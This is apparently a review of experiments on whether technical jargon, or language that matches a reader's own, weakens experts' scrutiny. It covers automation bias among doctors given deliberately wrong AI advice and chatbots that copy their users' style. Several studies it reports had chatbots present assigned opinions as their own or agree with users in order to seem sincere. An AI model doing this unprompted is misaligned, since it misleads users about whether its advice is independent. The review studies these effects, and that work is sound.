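Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, compared readers with different training. The participants were 200 Americans, recruited online, who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two studies and rated each study's quality from 0 to 100. One study was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of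 "sequential effects" to one of the abstracts, chosen at random for each reader. The equation in that sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

On average, readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The difference was 6.6 points among the 84 readers with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other areas, such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, it was −1.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

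Eriksson also reports no effect among medical graduates, but there were only 16 of them. Their average difference was 3.0 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. They could have been as impressed as the social scientists or not impressed at all, so we can learn little about doctors from this result.

Knowing the subject of the abstracts doesn't seem to have protected readers. Both abstracts were from social science, yet the equation impressed the group that included the social scientists. General research experience didn't help either. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Familiarity with mathematics is a more likely explanation for the difference between groups, although Eriksson cautions that the experiment did not test mathematical training itself. If familiarity with the added language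 protects readers, specialists have that protection when they read their own professional register.

However, the readers with scientific training didn't clearly mark the abstract down for its meaningless equation. Some may have recognised that it was meaningless and decided that it didn't affect the research, while others may have skipped it. Only the first group would have detected an error, and we can't tell the two groups apart from the ratings.

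Experiments with neuroscience support the same conclusion. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant information about the brain. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view, and the circular one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. The irrelevant information was that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe.

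Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* that adding neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course, but not to 48 neuroscience experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. The students' ratings suggest that slight familiarity with a field's vocabulary isn't enough to protect readers, though 22 people is a small sample.

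Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from people without a high school diploma to postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. In their statistical model, the benefit disappears between a science degree and a PhD in neuroscience or a related field, and above that point the neuroscience lowers ratings. They modeled each step in expertise as making an equal difference, so the turning point is approximate.

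Even among laypeople, the effect is modest. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect overall, stronger on people's satisfaction with an explanation than on jury verdicts, which are closer to practical decisions. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three experiments that failed to replicate a related finding that irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, makes the explanation more appealing. If useless jargon has little influence on laypeople, it is unlikely to have a large influence on experts, who can evaluate it.

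### Resisting jargon and recognising a bad explanation

Experts who resist irrelevant jargon may still fail to recognise a bad explanation. Participants in an online experiment by Väth and colleagues rated good explanations 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3. The gap did not reliably widen with expertise, and some experts rated circular explanations 2 or 3. The researchers suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own field.

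But only 84 participants had a PhD or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, and each participant rated at most four explanations, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage for experts. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in six sciences and in philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that the experts in that study gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much larger gap.

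The ratings also roughly indicate whether jargon makes readers worse at telling good explanations from bad ones (discrimination) or more lenient toward both (criterion). An equal rise in ratings for good and bad explanations suggests leniency, while a narrower gap between them suggests poorer discrimination. In the 2008 study, adding neuroscience especially raised novices' ratings of circular explanations, which suggests poorer discrimination. In the online experiment, its effect did not differ reliably between good and circular explanations, which looks more like leniency.

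Väth and colleagues also report a classroom experiment in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation from −2 to 2. Without neuroscience, the good explanation averaged 0.83 and the circular one −0.04, a gap of 0.87. With neuroscience, the averages were 0.28 and 0.07, a gap of 0.21. The jargon did not impress the students, but it lowered their ratings of the good explanation, so they distinguished less clearly between good and bad.

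All of these students read about the same psychological finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a study that measures only whether jargon raises ratings could miss this kind of decline in readers' ability to tell good from bad.

### Management professors and plain prose

Armstrong's study comes closest to testing how experts read writing in their own register, and its results are less reassuring about them. Armstrong took the concluding sections of four papers from management journals and wrote an easier version of each, along with a more difficult version of two. Thirty-two management faculty at three American universities each read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

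| Subject of the passage | Easy version | Original | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments for answering mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| Decisions about leaving a queue | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The professors rated the easy versions significantly lower than the others. Armstrong treats this as modest support for the idea that academics gain prestige from unintelligible writing. But the originals scored higher than the difficult versions in both cases where the two were compared. The professors seem to have preferred their journals' ordinary style to much plainer writing, rather than preferring obscurity. The easy versions were much easier to read than even the easiest of the management journals, so they may have sounded unprofessional.

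The result therefore fits the idea that experts trust text more when it sounds like a colleague. It fits less well with Armstrong's proposed mechanism, in which readers who can't understand a text justify the time they spent on it by deciding it must be advanced. That mechanism would lead readers to favour the difficult versions, and it wouldn't apply to professional language that an expert understands easily.

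Armstrong also compared ten management journals and found that the more prestigious ones were generally harder to read, with a correlation of 0.67. But prestigious journals may publish more difficult ideas, so he rewrote the passages in the second test.

The rewriting may not have kept the content constant. Armstrong removed unnecessary words (generally adjectives and adverbs), replaced difficult words with easier ones and split long sentences. Armstrong saw no change in the content but doesn't mention an independent check. Removing an adverb such as "probably" would turn a cautious conclusion into a confident one, and a professor could reasonably rate the research lower for that.

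The passage about queues also accounts for much of the difference. Its original version scored 1.7 points higher than its easy version, while the average gap for the other three passages was about 0.5.

Armstrong measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. The index counts "hyperkalaemia" and "unfortunately" the same way, so it measures general difficulty rather than professional vocabulary. A passage could score as much easier and still keep most of its technical terms.

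### Useless jargon and plausible mistakes

Apart from Armstrong's study, the experiments suggest that jargon mostly sways people who don't know the field it comes from. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which technical wording makes all readers less critical. It is weaker evidence against the idea that familiar wording makes experts less careful. An equation may impress a sociologist because it is hard to understand, but a cardiologist might read past the word "hyperkalaemia" because it is so ordinary.

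The additions used in the experiments were also useless, rather than plausible and wrong. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* explains that the neuroscience jargon was irrelevant mainly because it restated the description in brain terms. A neuroscientist can dismiss such a remark for explaining nothing, without finding anything false in it. By contrast, "start spironolactone to correct the hyperkalaemia" is relevant and specific, so to reject it a doctor has to compare it with what they know about the drug.

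To test whether experts catch errors in their own register, researchers would need to change each experiment. In the Dr Fox study, game theorists would need to read transcripts, so that the actor's charm could not influence them, and some of the transcripts would need to be correct. Eriksson could have shown mathematicians abstracts from their own field, some containing a false result, and given the result as an equation to some readers and in words to others.

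Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations would be a good starting point if researchers added a false step to some versions and gave them to specialists. To adapt the neuroscience experiments, researchers would need to have experts judge claims about the brain itself, including some that name the wrong region, in both technical and plain language.

Armstrong's experiment would need the fewest changes, because it already gave professors several wordings of texts from their own field. Some passages would have to contain mistakes, and independent reviewers would have to confirm that the different wordings made the same claims. The professors would then say whether anything in the passage was wrong, instead of rating how competent the research seemed.

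## Doctors given wrong advice by a machine

In the experiments on jargon, readers judged how good a text seemed. Medical researchers have run a harder test, in which doctors make a diagnosis with help from a machine that is sometimes wrong. The results leave little doubt that trained people follow bad advice in their own field. They are much weaker evidence about register, because none of the researchers varied it.

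### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram from BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading findings in breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

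The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for the 11 moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the five very experienced ones. That last group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which could mean unnecessary tests.

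In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this one did, and that no patient depended on the readings. The effect of these differences is hard to predict. Radiologists may check more carefully when a patient's health is at stake. But people answering Moses questions caught a smaller share of errors when errors were rare, so radiologists might also catch a smaller share of a good system's mistakes.

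### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment that researchers in Lahore ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the physicians received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Everyone could also use conventional resources, and nobody had to consult the chatbot.

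Three physicians graded the participants' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

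The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the difference between these averages. If the averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three without planted errors, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, they lowered the scores of those who consulted it by about 33 points on each flawed case.

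The trial can't show whether the AI course helped, because everyone had taken it. A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different safeguard. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations.

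Cues outside the text can therefore reduce the damage from bad advice. The doctors may not have become more careful in general, since a red light shows them which cases to check.

### Harm or missing help

Both the mammogram experiment and the Lahore trial compared wrong advice with correct advice. The difference between the two has two parts:

correct advice − wrong advice = (correct advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice)

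The gap between radiologists' accuracy with correct advice and with wrong advice includes both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. For the very experienced radiologists, the gap was 36.8 points. If they would have been right 75% of the time on their own, 7.3 points came from the help and 29.5 from the harm. If they would have been right only 50% of the time, the harm was 4.5 points.

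Neither experiment had an unaided condition that could settle this. The registered plan for the Lahore trial, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), was to give both groups access to ChatGPT-4o. Unaided readings of the mammograms would also have shown whether the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the others.

Trials differ on how much a language model helps doctors. In one that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex cases and scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If correct advice helped as little in Lahore, harm from wrong advice accounts for almost all of the gap there.

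*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a larger benefit. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. A benefit of that size, 12.3 points, would account for about half of the estimated 23-point gap on the flawed cases in Lahore.

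Experiments that also test people without AI do find harm from wrong advice. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

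In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but in some consultations the doctor couldn't see them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. About 70% of the matches that looked like deference would therefore have happened anyway, presumably because a misleading case can lead a doctor and a machine to the same mistake.

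The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the assistant's manufacturer. But the comparison shows that counting every match between a doctor's answer and a machine's wrong answer as automation bias overstates the bias, because some of those doctors would have made the same mistake alone.

### Experience and obvious errors

In the mammogram experiment, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but didn't remove it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues found much stronger protection against wrong advice in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). Twenty radiology residents in Ankara read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Each case had a version with a correct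 estimate and a version with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Differences in difficulty between cases therefore can't explain the result.

The percentages in the table show how often doctors chose the right BI-RADS category in the mammogram experiment and the right next step, such as a biopsy, in the Ankara study.

| Readers | Right answer, correct advice | Right answer, wrong advice | Approximate d′ |
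|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% | 0.6 |
| Advanced residents (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% | 2.6 |

The last column uses the percentages to estimate roughly how well each group distinguished wrong advice from correct advice. A right answer despite wrong advice counts as a hit, and a wrong answer despite correct advice counts as a false alarm. The inexperienced radiologists had a hit rate of 0.198 and a false-alarm rate of 0.203, so they rejected correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. The true values may be higher, because a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong answer doesn't count as a hit. Without unaided readings, we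 can't tell how much of the weakness came from the AI rather than the difficulty of the cases.

Experience alone can't explain these differences, because residents in their fourth or fifth year of training resisted wrong advice far better than radiologists with more than 15 years of experience. The errors in Ankara were probably easier to see. Participants read written findings instead of interpreting images, and the wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, which suggests that they noticed the errors easily.

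*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the unaided condition that both of these studies lacked. Nine radiologists in Munich checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm.

The three inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those vessels as certainly free of an aneurysm when they read on their own, but only 23.3% when they saw the false marks. The three moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, a change that was not statistically significant, and the three most experienced stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect on experts.

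The AI also helped the inexperienced readers most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the most experienced readers found 94% without it and 97% with it. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 stroke study, shows a similar pattern for treatment decisions. Support from a language model raised non-specialists' accuracy from 60.0% to 84.6%, but expert specialists' gain was not statistically significant.

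Comparing results under correct and wrong advice exaggerates how much better experts resist errors, because novices gain more from correct advice. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using unaided reading as the baseline, and experience still appeared to protect readers.

Specialty may matter as well as seniority. Liu and colleagues report that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with incorrect AI output more often than others. This supports the idea that knowledge of the field protects readers, and matched register would have to overcome that protection for experts to miss more mistakes. If matched register does reduce scrutiny, the effect on specialists may be small when an error is obvious and larger when it is subtle.

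### Doctors who follow advice they doubt

A doctor may notice that advice is wrong and follow it anyway. Two of the radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that the aneurysm was there. One radiologist added that referring doctors also become uneasy about such findings, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the AI.

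When the AI estimate was wrong, the Ankara residents followed it to the wrong next step in 19.4% of the cases that they had classified correctly. The study had no unaided condition, so some of them might have made the same choice without the AI. The early-stage residents had less confidence in the wrong estimates than in the correct ones, with median ratings of 3 and 4 out of 5.

These cases look like the strong form of automation bias, not the weak, unthinking form expected from matched register. An experiment that records only the final decision would count both forms. To study register, researchers would also need to ask doctors whether anything in the advice was wrong, as a separate question from what they would do for the patient.

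### What fluent language adds

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw a category and a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image), but no prose. Those in Munich saw marks on a scan. The British screening readers did worse when the AI failed to mark a cancer. Large automation bias therefore doesn't require fluent language, let alone language that sounds like a colleague.

NEJM Clinician introduces the Lahore trial with the question of how vulnerable doctors are to a "fluency trap". The trial can't measure this, because both groups had access to ChatGPT's prose and only the correctness of the advice differed. Register could have contributed a lot or nothing to the 14-point difference.

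Comparing the trial with the mammogram experiment doesn't show whether prose is safer than a bare category either. The inexperienced radiologists lost 60 points with a bare category, but they saw a suggestion for every image, while the Lahore physicians could ignore the chatbot. The two experiments also scored different tasks.

Sánchez, reviewing the wider evidence, similarly concludes that fluent, assured language could plausibly increase automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Sánchez also suggests that chatbot advice may be hard to reject because it is hard to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. If so, doctors might defer to a chatbot whatever its wording. Precise technical terms could even make checking easier for a specialist, as the rival hypothesis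 predicts.

Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. The experiment varied the label rather than the register, but if doctors don't trust advice more when it is labelled as a human expert's, a machine that only writes like an expert may gain little extra trust.

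Doctors also don't adopt fluent advice automatically. In the trial where physicians scored 76% with GPT-4, the model alone scored 92% on the same cases. Physicians who had copied good answers from it would have scored much higher. The trial didn't measure why they failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

A dermatology experiment published in August 2026 comes closer to testing the effect of prose. Columbia DBMI, the department of lead author Orson Xu, describes the experiment in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students were noticeably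 more likely to defer to the tool.

This protection was weaker when physicians saw the AI's answer before making their own judgment. They then deferred to it more, especially when a language model's explanation came with it. Prose may therefore influence doctors who have not yet formed an opinion. However, the explanation added reasons as well as fluent wording, and it was in plain language rather than the register doctors use when writing to each other. The experiment doesn't show whether a technical explanation would have made the physicians defer more or helped them find its flaws.

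### Referral reports in two Chinese hospitals

A large trial in ordinary practice found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote a referral report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Each patient saw one of 111 specialists, who read the report just before the consultation. For patients who hadn't used the chatbot, the report gave only their age and sex.

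Experiments in which doctors edited AI-drafted messages had raised the concern that doctors might adopt a model's assessment without thinking for themselves. Tao and colleagues tested whether a statistical classifier could tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance (P = 0.81). They also compared history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment plans separately and found no significant differences.

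This is good evidence from real consultations against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the specialists caught the chatbot's errors, because the researchers planted none. Suppose 5% of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and the specialists accepted half of these. Only 2.5% of the notes would then contain an error from the chatbot, and a classifier looking for general differences between the groups would probably miss it.

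Seventy-two of the 111 specialists found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The specialists spent an average of only 15 seconds reading each of its reports, and consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot alone than for those who hadn't used it.

In a separate comparison, the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the two openly disagreed in between 2.8% and 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. Where they agreed, the specialist may have reached the same conclusion independently or taken it from the report.

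The chatbot wrote its reports for specialists to read before a consultation, so they resemble matched register in practice more closely than a category or a heatmap does. Researchers could test whether such reports lead specialists into error by finding the ones whose diagnoses later proved wrong and checking how often the specialist's notes repeated the mistake. They would also need to run the chatbot on similar patients without showing the specialist its report, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their hidden suggestions, to see how often the specialist would have made the same mistake anyway.

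## AI advisers that copy their users' style

In the medical trials, the advice was sometimes wrong, but the researchers didn't vary its wording. In some experiments with laypeople, a chatbot either adopted the user's way of talking or didn't, and the researchers measured whether matching made users trust it more or follow its advice more often. None of these experiments matched a professional register or planted errors, but they do test part of the hypothesis, that people defer more to a machine that sounds like them.

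### Three stocks and an adviser with an assigned opinion

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, an argument for buying the stock and an argument against. Participants then discussed their rankings with an adviser running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

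The researchers chose three companies that were all reasonable investments, so no single ranking was correct. They assigned the adviser one of the six possible rankings, regardless of what the participant had chosen, and instructed it to present that ranking as its own judgment. The adviser argued for its top company, compared the first with the second and the second with the third, and then summed up.

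The adviser varied in two ways. Each variation applied to half of the participants, which made four groups of 60 (a 2 × 2 design):

- **Matched style:** The adviser adjusted its tone, punctuation, hedging and length of reply to the participant's answers on a personality questionnaire. For a very extraverted participant, it wrote energetically, with exclamation marks and emojis. Without matching, it made plain statements in a flat tone.
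- **Matched arguments:** The adviser tied every reply to a fact about the participant's life, such as their job, age or income, and appealed to their values. It might tell a participant that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Without matching, it had no such personal information.

The evidence and the order of the arguments were the same in all four groups. Matching the arguments therefore changed their framing, while matching the style came closer to changing the register.

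To measure movement towards the adviser, Rahman and colleagues added up how many places each company in a participant's ranking was from its position in the adviser's ranking. Suppose the adviser's ranking is A, B, C and a participant starts with C, A, B. Company C is two places off and the others are one place off each, so the distance is 4. If the participant ends with A, C, B, only B and C are off, by one place each, and the distance is 2. The participant has moved 4 − 2 = 2 points towards the adviser.

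### Who changed their ranking

The table shows how many participants in each group changed their ranking after the conversation.

| | Plain style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|
| General arguments | 16 of 60 (26.7%) | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |
| Matched arguments | 33 of 60 (55.0%) | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |

Matched arguments raised the overall share from 35.0% to 59.2%. They also increased average movement towards the adviser from 0.98 to 1.48 points and roughly doubled the odds of greater movement (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

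The effect of matched style is less certain. With the plain style, 40.8% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 53.3% with the matched style, an odds ratio of 1.72 (1.01 to 2.93). The difference was just statistically significant on its own (p = 0.044), but not after correction for the eight measures of participants' decisions that the researchers tested (p = 0.351). The interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 25 percentage points, so matched style may have had no effect or one as large as that of matched arguments.

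However, matched style did not bring participants closer to the adviser than plain style did. They moved 1.22 points on average with the matched style and 1.25 with the plain one. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, is about −0.43 to 0.37, so matched style could still have increased movement by up to three-quarters as much as matched arguments did.

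If matched style did lead more people to change their ranking, some of them must have changed it without moving it closer to the adviser's. That doesn't look like a loss of scrutiny, because someone who had become more trusting would adopt the adviser's ranking.

### Ratings of the adviser

Neither matched style nor matched arguments reliably changed participants' ratings of the adviser on seven measures, including trustworthiness, intelligence and whether its ranking was right. On that last question, the average was 5.46 out of 7 with the plain style and 5.35 with the matched one. The interval for the difference is fairly narrow, so matched style is unlikely to have raised this rating by more than a quarter of a point.

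This counts against the idea that people find a machine more believable when it talks like them. But ratings were a poor guide to decisions in this experiment, since matched arguments changed many people's rankings and left the same ratings unchanged. Participants noticed the effect, rating the adviser's influence on them at an average of 5.20 out of 7 with matched arguments and 4.46 without. Those who had disagreed most with the adviser at the start rated its ranking as less right but moved further towards it, partly because they had further to go. Like some of the doctors given wrong advice, they may have followed a recommendation they doubted.

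The style matching was also subtle. Participants rated how similar the adviser's style was to their own, and how well it suited them, at 4.72 out of 7 when it was plain and 5.23 when it was matched. Matching the arguments raised the corresponding rating much more, from 3.39 to 5.57. A cardiologist would notice the difference between a clinical letter and a patient leaflet far more easily than these investors noticed the change in tone.

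Conversations were slightly shorter with the matched style, averaging 11.5 messages, and 12.7 without it. Participants may have questioned the adviser less, which would suggest less scrutiny, or the adviser's replies may have taken longer to read. Matched arguments shortened conversations by about as much.

Exclamation marks may suit an extravert, but they don't suggest that the writer knows about finance. Technical language can suggest expertise as well as similarity, so specialists might respond to an adviser that matches their professional register even if investors don't respond to one that matches their personality.

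The task also can't show whether people missed errors. Every ranking was defensible, so the adviser's ranking contained no mistake for participants to catch or miss. Researchers could adapt the experiment by having the adviser misquote some figures from the companies' information cards, which participants could consult throughout the conversation. They could then count, for each style, how many people noticed the wrong figures and how many objected to correct ones.

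### More experienced investors

Rahman and colleagues also compared participants by experience, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. The 88 participants who called themselves advanced or expert investors moved 0.96 points towards the adviser on average, compared with 1.40 for the 152 beginners and intermediates. The advanced and expert investors were also less likely to change their ranking (38.6% compared with 52.0%). Neither difference was statistically significant after correction.

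The experienced investors felt less influenced by the adviser, and their confidence in their ranking rose less after the conversation (by 4.0 points out of 100, compared with 8.8). They also gave the adviser more moral trust, rating it as more ethical and sincere (5.46 compared with 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7). Thinking well of the adviser evidently didn't make them more likely to follow it. This mildly supports the view that knowledge protects people even when they trust the source.

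Participants rated their own experience, which is not the same as expertise. Only nine called themselves experts, and nobody tested what they knew. People who rate themselves highly may also be more confident in their first answer, whether or not it is good.

The hypothesis depends on whether matched style affects experienced people in particular. The researchers found no reliable interaction between experience and style, but the experiment was too small to determine whether one exists. Only 36 experienced investors talked to an adviser with the plain style and 52 to one with the matched style. The margin of error for the interaction is about 0.8 points of movement either way, which is larger than the whole effect of matched arguments.

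### Shared opinions and a shared manner

A larger experiment also found little benefit from matching personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the UK discussed a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a chatbot running on GPT-5. The researchers randomly made the chatbot extraverted or introverted, and had it argue for or against.

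Participants found the chatbot more competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion (standardised effects of 0.19 and 0.22), but not when it shared their personality (−0.06 and −0.07). Introverts rated the introverted chatbot lower than extraverts did, perhaps because neither they nor the chatbot kept the conversation going.

If a model that sounds like a colleague has also picked up a specialist's opinion, the specialist may trust it because it agrees with them rather than because of its register. But agreement may not affect decisions in the same way. Participants in one experiment changed their minds more after talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, although they rated it as less persuasive.

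Other studies have found that people like a machine that talks as they do. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants preferred whichever agent matched their conversational style. According to *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025), several studies found that reusing a user's words improved people's impressions of the agent.

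People can like an agent without deferring to it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruijten in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system but didn't make it more persuasive. The 2019 paper reports that human pairs who trusted each other more also repeated more of each other's words, but trust may cause the repetition rather than result from it. Pairs who repeated more negative words tended to trust each other less.

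### A companion chatbot that kept adapting

Deliberate mimicry can also make a chatbot less appealing. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 Americans chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot, designed for friendly conversation rather than advice. For half of them, the chatbot kept to one friendly, moderately formal style. For the others, a program analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and adjusted the chatbot's instructions, for example to make it more casual if the user wrote informally.

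Participants were more satisfied with the chatbot that kept to one style, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought it adapted to them more, rating it 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74 for the other chatbot, even though only the other one adapted. Brandt and Wang suggest that constant adjustments made the adapting chatbot seem inconsistent, but they did not test this explanation.

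The result is weak evidence about mimicry, because the two chatbots matched their users' function words equally well on average. The program's only measurable benefit was to keep the match from declining during the conversation. Models copy some of their users' language without being told to, so the fixed-style chatbot wasn't a clean comparison. The experiment may show only that people dislike a style that keeps changing. That would matter less for specialists. A cardiologist's register stays much the same from one message to the next, so a model could match it without constant adjustment.

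### Agreement in a professional tone

Professional language might also make a model's agreement look sincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The chatbot either came round to the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the participant warmly or kept to a neutral, professional style.

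When the chatbot was full of praise, participants found it less authentic if it agreed with them (3.55 out of 7) than if it presented both sides (4.03). When its style was neutral, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09) than if it presented both sides (3.71). One participant who got agreement in the neutral style thought the chatbot agreed because the participant had made good points, not because of its programming, although it had been instructed to support whatever opinion the participant expressed.

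A medical specialist could also mistake a model's reply for an independent second opinion when the model has only adopted the specialist's own wrong diagnosis. This may be more likely if the model writes in the sober style of a consultant's letter than if it praises the specialist's insight, since flattery may arouse suspicion.

But the evidence for this is thin. The interaction between agreement and style was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither difference is reliable on its own. Participants barely noticed the contrast in style, rating the chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and praise in one version and 4.81 in the other. Sun and Wang also report that agreement affected trust through perceived authenticity, but participants rated both after the conversation, so the ratings don't establish which affected the other.

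Every participant in the neutral condition got the same style, however they wrote, so this condition didn't test register matching either. Sun and Wang acknowledge that the neutral style may also have been formal. We therefore can't tell whether agreement seemed more sincere because the language was professional or because the praise was gone.

### The language of the user's own group

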